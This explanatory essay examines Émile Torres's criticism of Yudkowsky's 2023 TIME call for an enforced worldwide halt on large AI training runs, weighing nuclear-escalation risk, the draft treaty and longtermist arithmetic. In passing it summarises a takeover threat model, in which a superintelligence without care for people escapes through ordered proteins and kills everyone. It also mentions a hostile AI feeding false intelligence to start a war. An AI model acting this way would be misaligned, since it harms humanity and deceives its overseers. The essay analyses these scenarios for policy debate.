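# Émile P. Torres's response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay on halting AI

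## What did Yudkowsky propose in TIME, and where does Torres's criticism come from?

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about artificial intelligence for some twenty years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs (the computations that produce new AI models) and wanted governments to be ready to bomb a data center that broke the ban. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who studies the history and ethics of human extinction, answered that the plan risked a nuclear war. Torres also took it as evidence of where a group of techno-utopian ideas popular in Silicon Valley can lead. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call these ideas TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements.

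Torres shares Yudkowsky's fear of AI. In August 2022, Torres published an article in The Washington Post headlined "How AI could accidentally extinguish mankind", and Torres has also argued for a moratorium on AI development. The two disagree about how much harm to accept for the sake of a halt and, in Torres's view, about what kind of future it should preserve.

### The six-month letter

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that came out the same day as his essay. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that they wanted the pause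 to be "public and verifiable". They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. Hundreds of people in AI and technology signed, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

Two days later, the organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not seeking a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

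Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He respected those who had and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed they had focused on the wrong danger and asked for too little time. The letter, which Stein-Perlman (2023) copied to an online forum in *FLI open letter*, begins with the risks of "human-competitive intelligence". Yudkowsky thought the danger starts later, when a system becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where that point lies, so a lab might pass it without noticing.

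AI research had taken more than sixty years to produce the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky estimated that making a superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could take at least half as long. He would have backed a six-month pause if anyone had a plan that needed only six months, but he saw none. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and he said DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

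Yudkowsky also explained why he appealed to governments instead of the labs. He wrote that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others would continue if they quit. He called this a collective action problem that the rest of humanity would have to solve for the industry.

### The essay's prediction and its demands

The core of the essay is a conditional prediction. If somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at practically every mental task, and does so under anything like present conditions, then the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Yudkowsky gets there in a few steps:

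- Current AI systems consist of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, and nobody knows how to make such a system care about people or about sentient life in general.
- An AI without that care need not hate anyone. It would simply have other uses for the atoms in human bodies.
- People would lose the resulting conflict. He compares it to the 11th century fighting the 21st.
- Keeping the AI inside computers would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that arrive by email. An AI could use them to build artificial organisms.
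- Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, and here the first failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky granted that humanity could in principle survive building something much smarter than itself, but he said this would take preparation, new scientific insight, and probably a different kind of AI from today's.

Yudkowsky therefore wants the moratorium on large training runs to be indefinite and worldwide, and to bind governments and militaries as well as companies. If the United States goes first, he writes, China needs to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. He considers one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and kept well short of talking or planning, but he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

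Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips companies use to train AI models, and would track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower that cap over the years. A fixed cap would allow more capable systems each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods.

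Two sentences on enforcement caused most of the argument. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence reports show a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This would allow a strike on a country that never signed the agreement, before its cluster was finished. Yudkowsky did not say who would judge the intelligence or how certain it would have to be.

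In the other sentence, Yudkowsky calls on states to make explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. In notes of 30 and 31 March, he added that he meant lawful force and a conventional strike, and that any use of nuclear weapons would come from the other side.

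The first half of that sentence is easier to accept than the second. If extinction means the death of everyone, and a nuclear war would leave survivors, then ranking extinction as the worse outcome is fairly uncontroversial. The second half accepts a risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of training runs, which may or may not end in extinction, so it depends on Yudkowsky's prediction about where such runs lead. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from a given run at one in a thousand could accept the ranking and still reject the airstrike.

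So much depends on the prediction, which Yudkowsky supports in the essay mostly with comparisons. Jakub Kraus reviewed the book-length version of the argument for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and found it vivid but unproven. He argued that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will learn and do before such a system exists. He did not think this uncertainty justified dismissing the risk, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. That seems right, though a small chance is a much better argument for inspections and limits on chips than for risking nuclear war.

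### The plan in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky restated the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The book's enforcement passage is somewhat more careful. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The 2023 essay did not use the word "conventional" or mention the options short of bombing, but it also accepted a risk of nuclear war.

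In the book, he and Soares also propose a specific limit: nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. In TIME, Yudkowsky had written only of "large" clusters. Clara Collier, a rationalist who takes AI risk seriously and disliked the book, noted in *More Was Possible* that developers use tens of thousands of GPUs for the largest training runs. The proposed threshold is more than a thousand times lower. A lab with nine such chips would be monitored but would not automatically have to give them up.

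Yudkowsky and Soares defend the low figure on the book's website, under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They concede that something would be lost, but argue that a limit that is too low only hampers a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too high kills everyone, so there is no sense in searching for the exact point where a cluster becomes dangerous. They add that nine of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would not affect ordinary home computers.

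They also want to ban some research, and the book proposes making it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. The reason is the same one that led the 2023 essay to propose lowering its cap on computing power over time. People who study existing models could discover more efficient algorithms and use them to build dangerous systems on hardware too small for inspectors to notice. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* found it understandable that they would want such measures given their beliefs, but complained that they had described their policies in the most shocking way possible.

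*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, gives a fuller version. It is meant as an illustration, and it describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Monitoring would start above the equivalent of 16 H100s, twice the book's figure. States would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in advance but could carry out smaller ones freely. An executive council of 15 states could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. This provision is more flexible than anything in the 2023 essay.

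The draft's most detailed provisions cover the use of force, which it calls "Protective Actions". A member state could act against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member state would first have to try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. It would have to keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians, state publicly what would make it stop, and renounce any aim of annexation or regime change.

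This is much more restrained than a single sentence about airstrikes, but two features of the original remain. First, any one member may decide to strike, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. Second, although members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, a country outside the treaty, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023, has made no such promise.

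### Torres's path

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and traces their interest in the end of the world to the talk of the Rapture they heard there. They later became an atheist, and for about a decade they wrote in support of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They also identified as a transhumanist and an effective altruist. Their book *The End* (2016) covers religious and secular ideas of the apocalypse, and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) is an introduction to existential risk. Before 2017 they contributed articles to the Future of Life Institute, which later published the six-month letter.

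The break came around 2019, and in 2021 Torres published a long critique of longtermism in the magazine Aeon. There and in later work, Torres worries that if the future could hold an astronomical number of happy lives, almost any present harm looks small beside a slight increase in the chance of reaching that future, and people who reason this way may excuse terrible things. Yudkowsky's proposal to risk nuclear war for the sake of humanity's survival was close to what Torres had warned about.

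### The seven letters

Torres explained the TESCREAL acronym publicly in a thread in mid-March 2023, two weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, so they already had the category in mind when they read it. Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in a paper that the journal First Monday published in April 2024.

The seven parts are these. The descriptions of the first four follow Ozy Brennan, who criticises the label in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

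- Transhumanism: people should develop and use technologies that enhance human beings, for example to give them indefinitely long lives or new senses.
- Extropianism: people should settle space and create, or turn into, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: the community around the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, concerned with sound reasoning and often with AI risk.
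- Effective altruism: a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism: improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle with shared founders and a common origin in twentieth-century eugenics, a grouping that Brennan and others reject. In a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and described the next three ideologies in the acronym as variations on it. Microsoft and Google pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, partly for profit, but Torres argued in the same article that one cannot explain the race to build it without the TESCREAL ideas.

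Torres counts Yudkowsky among the central figures, and much in his career supports this view. He has called himself a transhumanist, and he started the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Collier recounts that he set up his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence and turned to the dangers only afterwards. He also contributed to the race he now wants to stop. Transformer reports that he introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited him with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

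This is why Torres can group Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down, with people who want to speed it up. Torres has described the public fight between effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who favour developing AI as fast as possible, as a "family dispute". On that view, Yudkowsky and the companies disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely now, and much less about whether a world transformed by one would be desirable.

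## Would enforcing the ban risk nuclear war?

Torres made the accusation about nuclear war at length in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, which Truthdig published on 23 August 2023, almost five months after the TIME essay. The article was part of a series on eugenics in the twenty-first century. In it, Torres recalls that in 2021 they had worried only about what longtermist ideas might lead people to excuse, since nobody in the movement was calling for pre-emptive violence. By 2023, they write, some TESCREALists wanted policies that could make a nuclear war more likely, and such a war could kill billions. Torres's main example is Yudkowsky.

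According to Torres, Yudkowsky reasons that an all-out nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, while a superintelligence would leave nobody. He therefore wants a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that might be developing AGI, even if a strike could set off a full nuclear exchange. This summary is fair and, if anything, generous to Yudkowsky, because his condition for a strike is that a country is building a GPU cluster, which it could want for many purposes short of AGI.

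Torres is less careful about the number of dead. They write of a nuclear war "that kills more than 8 billion people", which in 2023 meant nearly everyone. Torres got this figure by taking the world's population and subtracting 40,000, a cautious figure for how many people the species needs to keep reproducing, because Yudkowsky had said in a post that enough people to rebuild should survive. It is not an estimate of how many people nuclear weapons would kill. Elsewhere in the article Torres writes only of billions of deaths, which is enough for the argument.

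They also compare the plan to a thought experiment by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the US president that someone in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who weighs that chance against an astronomical number of future lives might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres finds this "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocates. The resemblance is real but fairly loose. Häggström's president acts on a minute probability and means to kill a whole population. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result of inaction, and his target would be a data center, though another country's retaliation could then cause mass deaths.

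### Conventional strikes and nuclear war

Some of the press went much further than Torres. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research, though he had not written that. Torres notes that Yudkowsky proposes only conventional first strikes, but asks why this matters if the result is nuclear war.

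Firing nuclear weapons first would make nuclear war certain, while bombing a data center with ordinary explosives would make it possible, with the risk depending on the target. If the owner has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, the chance may be slight. The Vice writer considered a strike between the United States and China. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, so the writer found it hard to imagine Americans reacting calmly to an airstrike on a data center in San Antonio, and concluded that any such strike between the two countries would start a war.

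Nuclear powers have bombed each other without starting a nuclear war. Indian aircraft attacked a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for several days before agreeing to a ceasefire. But neither side was trying to destroy something the other considered essential to its survival, and a government might well consider its most advanced AI project essential.

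Yudkowsky addressed this question months before Torres's article, in two Twitter notes dated 30 and 31 March 2023 that accompany a reposted copy of the TIME essay. He was answering critics in general, and he does not seem to have replied to Torres directly on this point since. He supports the taboo against nuclear first use, but in the 31 March note he says the allies should destroy the data center even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. So he accepts the premise of Torres's question, that a conventional strike could end in nuclear war.

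### The Russian GPU farm

To explain why, Yudkowsky imagines that Britain, the United States and China believe large training runs could wipe out humanity. Russia stays outside their agreement, starts building a large GPU farm, and promises to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

If the allies would strike despite Russia's nuclear threat, the worst thing they can do is leave Russia in doubt about it. Russia might assume that the threat will make them back down, and keep building. The allies would then attack, Russia would retaliate, and both sides would be in a war that neither wanted. If Russia knows that the attack will come, it has little reason to build, because building would only lead to a bombed data center and a war. Yudkowsky therefore wants the allies to announce their intention early and clearly. He adds that this would be good advice even if the allies were wrong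 about AI, since Russia's decision depends on what they believe and will do.

That seems right, but it shows only that the allies should be open about an intention they already have, and Torres objects to the intention itself. Yudkowsky says the allies would not let Russia proceed if they saw "some risk" of annihilation, even if nuclear retaliation were certain. Some risk is not enough to justify accepting certain retaliation, at least if one counts only people now alive.

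A rough calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the cluster, left alone, kills everyone, and *q* the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war. Let *E* be the number of deaths from extinction and *N* the number from the war. If the strike ends the danger for good, it saves lives on average only when

*p* × *E* > *q* × *N*

Suppose extinction means 8 billion deaths and a nuclear war 5 billion. If retaliation is certain, as in Yudkowsky's example, the strike is worth it only if *p*, the chance that the cluster causes extinction, exceeds 62.5 percent. If the chance of nuclear war is one in ten, the threshold falls to 6.25 percent. Someone who puts *p* at 1 percent should accept a strike only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.6 percent. The case for a strike is weaker still if the owner can rebuild somewhere else.

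Yudkowsky's estimate easily meets the highest threshold, because he considers extinction the obvious outcome of building a superintelligence under present conditions. Governments with more ordinary estimates would not meet it, but they could reach his conclusion by also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. That makes *E* so large that even a small *p* can justify almost anything. Torres warned about this kind of reasoning in longtermism.

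### Would the threat work?

Some effective altruists, whose movement is one of the seven in Torres's acronym, also disliked the plan, for practical reasons. Suppose that China's leader declared AI an existential threat and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI, or Chinese aircraft would bomb Silicon Valley. The Americans would almost certainly refuse. They might suspect a bluff, and they would fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who saw the threat work. They would probably hide their data centers and speed up their AI research in the hope of finding a defence. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller than before.

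The comparison leaves out that, under Yudkowsky's proposal, the countries enforcing the ban would have shut down their own clusters. A rule is easier to accept from rivals who already follow it, but I wouldn't expect this to persuade a government that had refused to join.

The same critics pointed out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options. It could spend trillions on safety research, or cut a defiant country off from chips, trade and the internet. A writer in Persuasion argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large, traceable industrial process. If so, a coalition could often keep chips from reaching a cluster long before it had to consider bombing one. The draft treaty on the book's website normally requires such measures before force.

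Governments might also bomb the wrong building because of bad intelligence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents a treaty based on research at Yudkowsky's institute and acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. A hostile AI might even try to make humans start a war by spreading false reports of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country, much like the false reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

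Leaving AI development alone could also lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises a study of preventive attacks by the research organisation RAND. The researchers think such attacks are most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the first country to get AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders have time to catch up and less reason to attack. A fair comparison would weigh the nuclear risk of Yudkowsky's treaty against that of an AI race, but nobody has a good estimate of either.

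The RAND researchers suggest reducing the danger with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attack would achieve less. That would also make Yudkowsky's ban harder to enforce. The leaders they describe risk using force because they believe they can avoid a general war, whereas Yudkowsky wants the allies to strike even if they expect one.

### Countries that never signed

In the note of 30 March, Yudkowsky responds to a different complaint, that he was calling for violence. He replies that politics rests on force and that writers ought to admit it. He says he learned this from George Orwell, who saw euphemisms for mass killing as a totalitarian tactic, and from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who thought unarmed citizens should not feel superior to the police and soldiers who defend them. In Yudkowsky's view, a law means prison for those who defy it, and a treaty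 may mean sanctions that starve families, or a shooting war. He invites critics to argue that his treaty is not worth these consequences. But he rejects the word "violence" because people normally distinguish lawful force from unlawful force. For example, he dislikes local rules that block new housing and grants that they too rest on force, but he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

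This defence works for countries that sign. A country that never signed has broken no promise by building a data center, and bombing it looks much more like war than policing. The difference came up again in April 2026, when Shapira debated the engineer John Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira argued that a policy is not a call for violence merely because it leads to an airstrike if somebody violates the treaty. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position. He said Yudkowsky made no exception for allies or for countries outside the treaty, so if there were too many GPUs under the Kremlin, the allies would have to bomb the Kremlin. Alioto was right about the text, which includes the phrase "a country outside the agreement".

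Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this in his note of 31 March. He agreed that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories, and that an alliance that threatens outsiders is "extraordinary". But he thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. He did not expect governments to adopt his version either, and he expected everyone to die.

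He offered as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Without that raid, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians dispute this, and some argue that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme, which would make Osirak a warning about how governments may respond to such strikes.

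Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the precedent covers only part of his proposal. Israel attacked an unfinished facility in Iraq because of what it might later produce, and the raid did not start a general war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case doesn't show how Russia would respond. Yudkowsky also proposes that treaty members act against a country outside the treaty, whereas Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq had.

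### Brennan's reply to Torres

Ozy Brennan answers Torres by name in Asterisk, arguing that almost anything one nuclear power does to another may affect the risk of nuclear war. Western help for Ukraine, for example, might have made a Russian nuclear strike more likely, but that did not oblige NATO to stand aside. Governments have to weigh nuclear war against other dangers, which Brennan thinks now include engineered pandemics and AI. Policymakers have made such calculations since 1945, so Torres is wrong to imply that only TESCREALists think this way.

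History supports Brennan's general point. For much of the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which is more than Yudkowsky asks for. Similar ideas about AI circulate among people concerned with the balance of power. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which any country that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

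Brennan goes too far in calling Yudkowsky's argument "no different" from these calculations. NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own forces out of the fighting, largely because they feared escalation. Yudkowsky would have the allies bomb a nuclear power's territory after it had promised a nuclear response. The Cold War threats also concerned an invasion that everyone would have recognised, while the case for bombing a data center depends on a disputed forecast about what someone might build in it.

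Brennan also argues that Torres has the same problem. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan has "no idea" how they would enforce it without some threat of military force. Brennan, much like Yudkowsky in his note of 30 March, regards silence about the downsides of one's own policy as a lack of intellectual honesty.

### Torres's own ban

Torres has since made their position more explicit. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they call for a permanent ban on all efforts to build superintelligence. They cite Stop AI as an ally. The group describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation and wants governments to impose the ban.

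In the same review, Torres repeats the charge that Yudkowsky would risk billions of deaths in a thermonuclear war. Torres does not say how governments should enforce the permanent ban, and does not seem to have answered Brennan elsewhere.

Torres's premises make the omission more awkward. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But Yudkowsky thinks people could learn to build a safe one, after which the ban could end. Torres doubts that anyone can keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and concludes that annihilation is inevitable if anybody ever builds a superintelligence. Torres's ban therefore has to hold against every country forever.

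Torres could still reply that supporting a ban does not commit anyone to enforcing it whatever the risk. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and other countries responded with sanctions rather than military strikes. Many people who want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons think that was the right choice. However, the world has so far survived North Korea having nuclear weapons, while on Torres's own account it would not survive a superintelligence.

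Torres does not think anyone is close to building such a system, so they can favour sanctions and diplomacy now without accepting much immediate danger from a country that refuses to comply. Yudkowsky thinks a lab could build one without noticing, which leaves far less time for measures that take years to work. But if a nuclear-armed country did come close and ignored the sanctions, Torres would have to choose between letting it continue and risking the kind of war they accuse Yudkowsky of inviting.

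## Does the proposal rest on hopes for a posthuman future?

Yudkowsky accepts a risk of nuclear war because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. In Truthdig, Torres argues that Yudkowsky also wants to protect a particular future, in which "posthuman" descendants of humanity settle space and run computer simulations full of trillions of happy digital beings. If Torres is right, anyone who does not share that hope has much less reason to accept the plan.

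According to Torres, TESCREALists believe in a future of near-infinite value and judge actions broadly as utilitarians do, by adding up the good and bad results. Torres concludes that such people could easily come to accept almost any sacrifice in the present.

### Bostrom's numbers and Häggström's objection

For the first premise, Torres relies mainly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. His estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> if it also includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe.

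Bostrom then multiplies these figures by very small probabilities. On the Earth-only estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. He gives the larger estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right and cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says even this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (By his own figures it should be ten billion times more than that, though by this point it hardly matters.)

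Torres takes Bostrom to mean that, if forced to choose, one should prefer a tiny reduction in existential risk to saving billions of actual people. Bostrom is more cautious, writing that "one might consequently argue" for this within a simplified theory in which the value of lives adds up regardless of when people live. He offers his practical rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb without "absolute validity". But he drops this caution in a passage Torres also quotes, where he calls existential risks the one kind of catastrophe that "must be avoided at any cost".

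Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also supports Torres's reading. It includes futures in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", and Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might qualify too. By that definition, a permanent ban on AI that held back technology in general could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Olle Häggström objected to this kind of arithmetic in his book *Here Be Dragons*, which Torres read in 2018, while they still belonged to the movement. His example is a nuclear attack on Germany meant to stop one man who has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the attack saves 8,000 lives on average and kills more than 80 million people. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count, it saves 10 billion on average and seems justified. Häggström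 was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking such calculations literally. He thought the calculations were too much like the old excuse that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

Torres had used this passage before, in 2021 essays. Avital Balwit replied in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Häggström resents this use of it because he supports longtermism, and that the passage shows longtermists examining the danger themselves. She also pointed out that Torres had quoted Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three and four" without its opening words, "for standard utilitarians", and added that Bostrom is not a utilitarian. Torres answered in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit got almost everything wrong and noted that she worked for Bostrom's institute. Her employer has no bearing on whether Torres left out those words, but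 Häggström's example is also no weaker because he supports longtermism.

### The post about survivors

Torres's main evidence about Yudkowsky himself is a Twitter post. Three days after the TIME essay, someone asked Yudkowsky how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI". He answered that there should be enough survivors, living close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a lasting food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." He later deleted the post because he worried people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike, which he opposes.

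Torres's figure of more than eight billion deaths comes from this post. Estimates of the smallest viable human population run from 150 to 40,000. In Truthdig, Torres subtracts 40,000 from the number of people alive and concludes that Yudkowsky would count the deaths of everyone else as "allowed" if humanity could still reach the stars one day.

The subtraction is correct, though it ignores the "room to spare", but the conclusion does not follow. The questioner chose the word "allowed" and asked for a limit, so Yudkowsky described the worst outcome he would still prefer to extinction. He did not say that his plan would kill that many people, or that so many deaths would be acceptable if a smaller loss were possible.

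In the post, however, Yudkowsky does prefer a devastated world with a few survivors to a world with AGI. Deterrence can't explain this preference as it does his notes of 30 and 31 March, which were about a threat that might stop Russia from building a data center. The preference is unsurprising in someone who expects AGI to leave no survivors, but it is a terrible one to act on if he is wrong.

Torres is right that Yudkowsky was also thinking of people not yet born, and his condition that the survivors be able to reproduce is better evidence of this than their number. If AGI would kill everyone and only people now alive mattered, a war that spared a hundred scattered people, too few and too far apart to have descendants, would still be better than AGI. But plenty of people want humanity to continue without caring whether it ever leaves Earth. In TIME Yudkowsky wrote about the deaths of everyone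 on Earth, and one phrase about the stars does not show that he would abandon his plan if humanity could never reach them.

The TIME essay itself contains better evidence, which Torres does not mention in the article. Yudkowsky considered exempting AI trained only on biology from the ban. In a later interview, he explained that he hoped to enhance human intelligence. He thought this "has a chance of going right" but saw no realistic chance of that with an extremely smart AI. This is a transhumanist hope, but he was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

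### Counting present and future lives

Whether the plan needs a posthuman future depends on how large the danger is. The following numbers are only illustrative. The comparison is the same as before, between the lives that extinction would cost (*E*) and those a nuclear war would cost (*N*), with *q* again the chance of the war. But a strike may remove only part of the danger, so let *r* be the amount by which it cuts the risk of extinction. It saves lives on balance if

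*r* × *E* > *q* × *N*

Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and the strike has a one-in-five chance of causing it. The strike would then kill a billion people on average. If *E* includes only the 8 billion people now alive, *r* must exceed 1 in 8. If it also includes 8 trillion future people, and the survivors of a nuclear war would recover and have those descendants, the threshold falls to about 1 in 8,000. With Bostrom's estimates, it falls much further.

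| Lives counted | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | 1 in 8 |
| The same people and 8 trillion future ones | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Bostrom's estimate for humans on Earth | 1 in 10 million |
| Bostrom's estimate with digital minds | 1 in 10<sup>43</sup> |

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. A strike that removed at least a seventh of that danger would pass the 1-in-8 test. Yudkowsky can therefore defend his plan without counting future people, posthuman or otherwise. Balwit notes that some people defend work on existential risk for the sake of current generations alone.

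People with lower estimates of the risk would have to count future people to reach the same conclusion. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10. With his figure, the strike would fail the first test even if it removed the whole danger, but it would pass easily if 8 trillion future people counted. Ord is not proposing airstrikes, but a government that shared his estimate and adopted longtermist arithmetic could decide they were justified, as Torres fears. It would not have to believe in posthumans, because 10<sup>16</sup> ordinary people living on Earth would be more than enough for the strike to pass.

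Nuclear war also looks worse when future people are counted. If there is a 1 percent chance that the survivors never recover, the threshold with 8 trillion future people rises from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 470. This fits Brennan's observation in Asterisk that longtermists are, if anything, more cautious about nuclear war than many politicians. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, lists nuclear security among the best ways it knows to improve the long-term future.

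### How bad does Torres think extinction would be?

Torres's bioethics paper explains why the post about survivors appalled them. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process can be bad, so nothing bad would happen if humanity died out because everyone freely decided not to have children. On a further-loss view, the absence of later generations is an additional loss, often a far greater one. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that the painful deaths of billions would be "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction.

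The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of the second view. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

Torres holds an equivalence view, "with some qualifications". For them, a war that leaves 40,000 people alive is almost exactly as bad as extinction, because extinction would add only 40,000 deaths to a toll of nearly eight billion. If the war in the illustrative example were that deadly, a strike with a 20% chance of causing it would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 20 percentage points to be justified. Someone who also counted 8 trillion future people would accept the strike if it lowered that probability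 by only 0.02 percentage points.

Even so, an equivalence view does not rule out Yudkowsky's plan. If the war would kill 5 billion people, adding up the deaths gives the same threshold of 1 in 8 as before, and Torres agrees that there may be very strong reasons to prevent extinction because of the suffering and death it would involve. Torres could still object that governments may not kill people to lower a risk, whatever the totals, but the paper is much more about which outcomes are bad than about which actions are wrong. Torres also describes themself there as "quite skeptical" of the AI doomer stance, so part of their disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how likely the catastrophe is.

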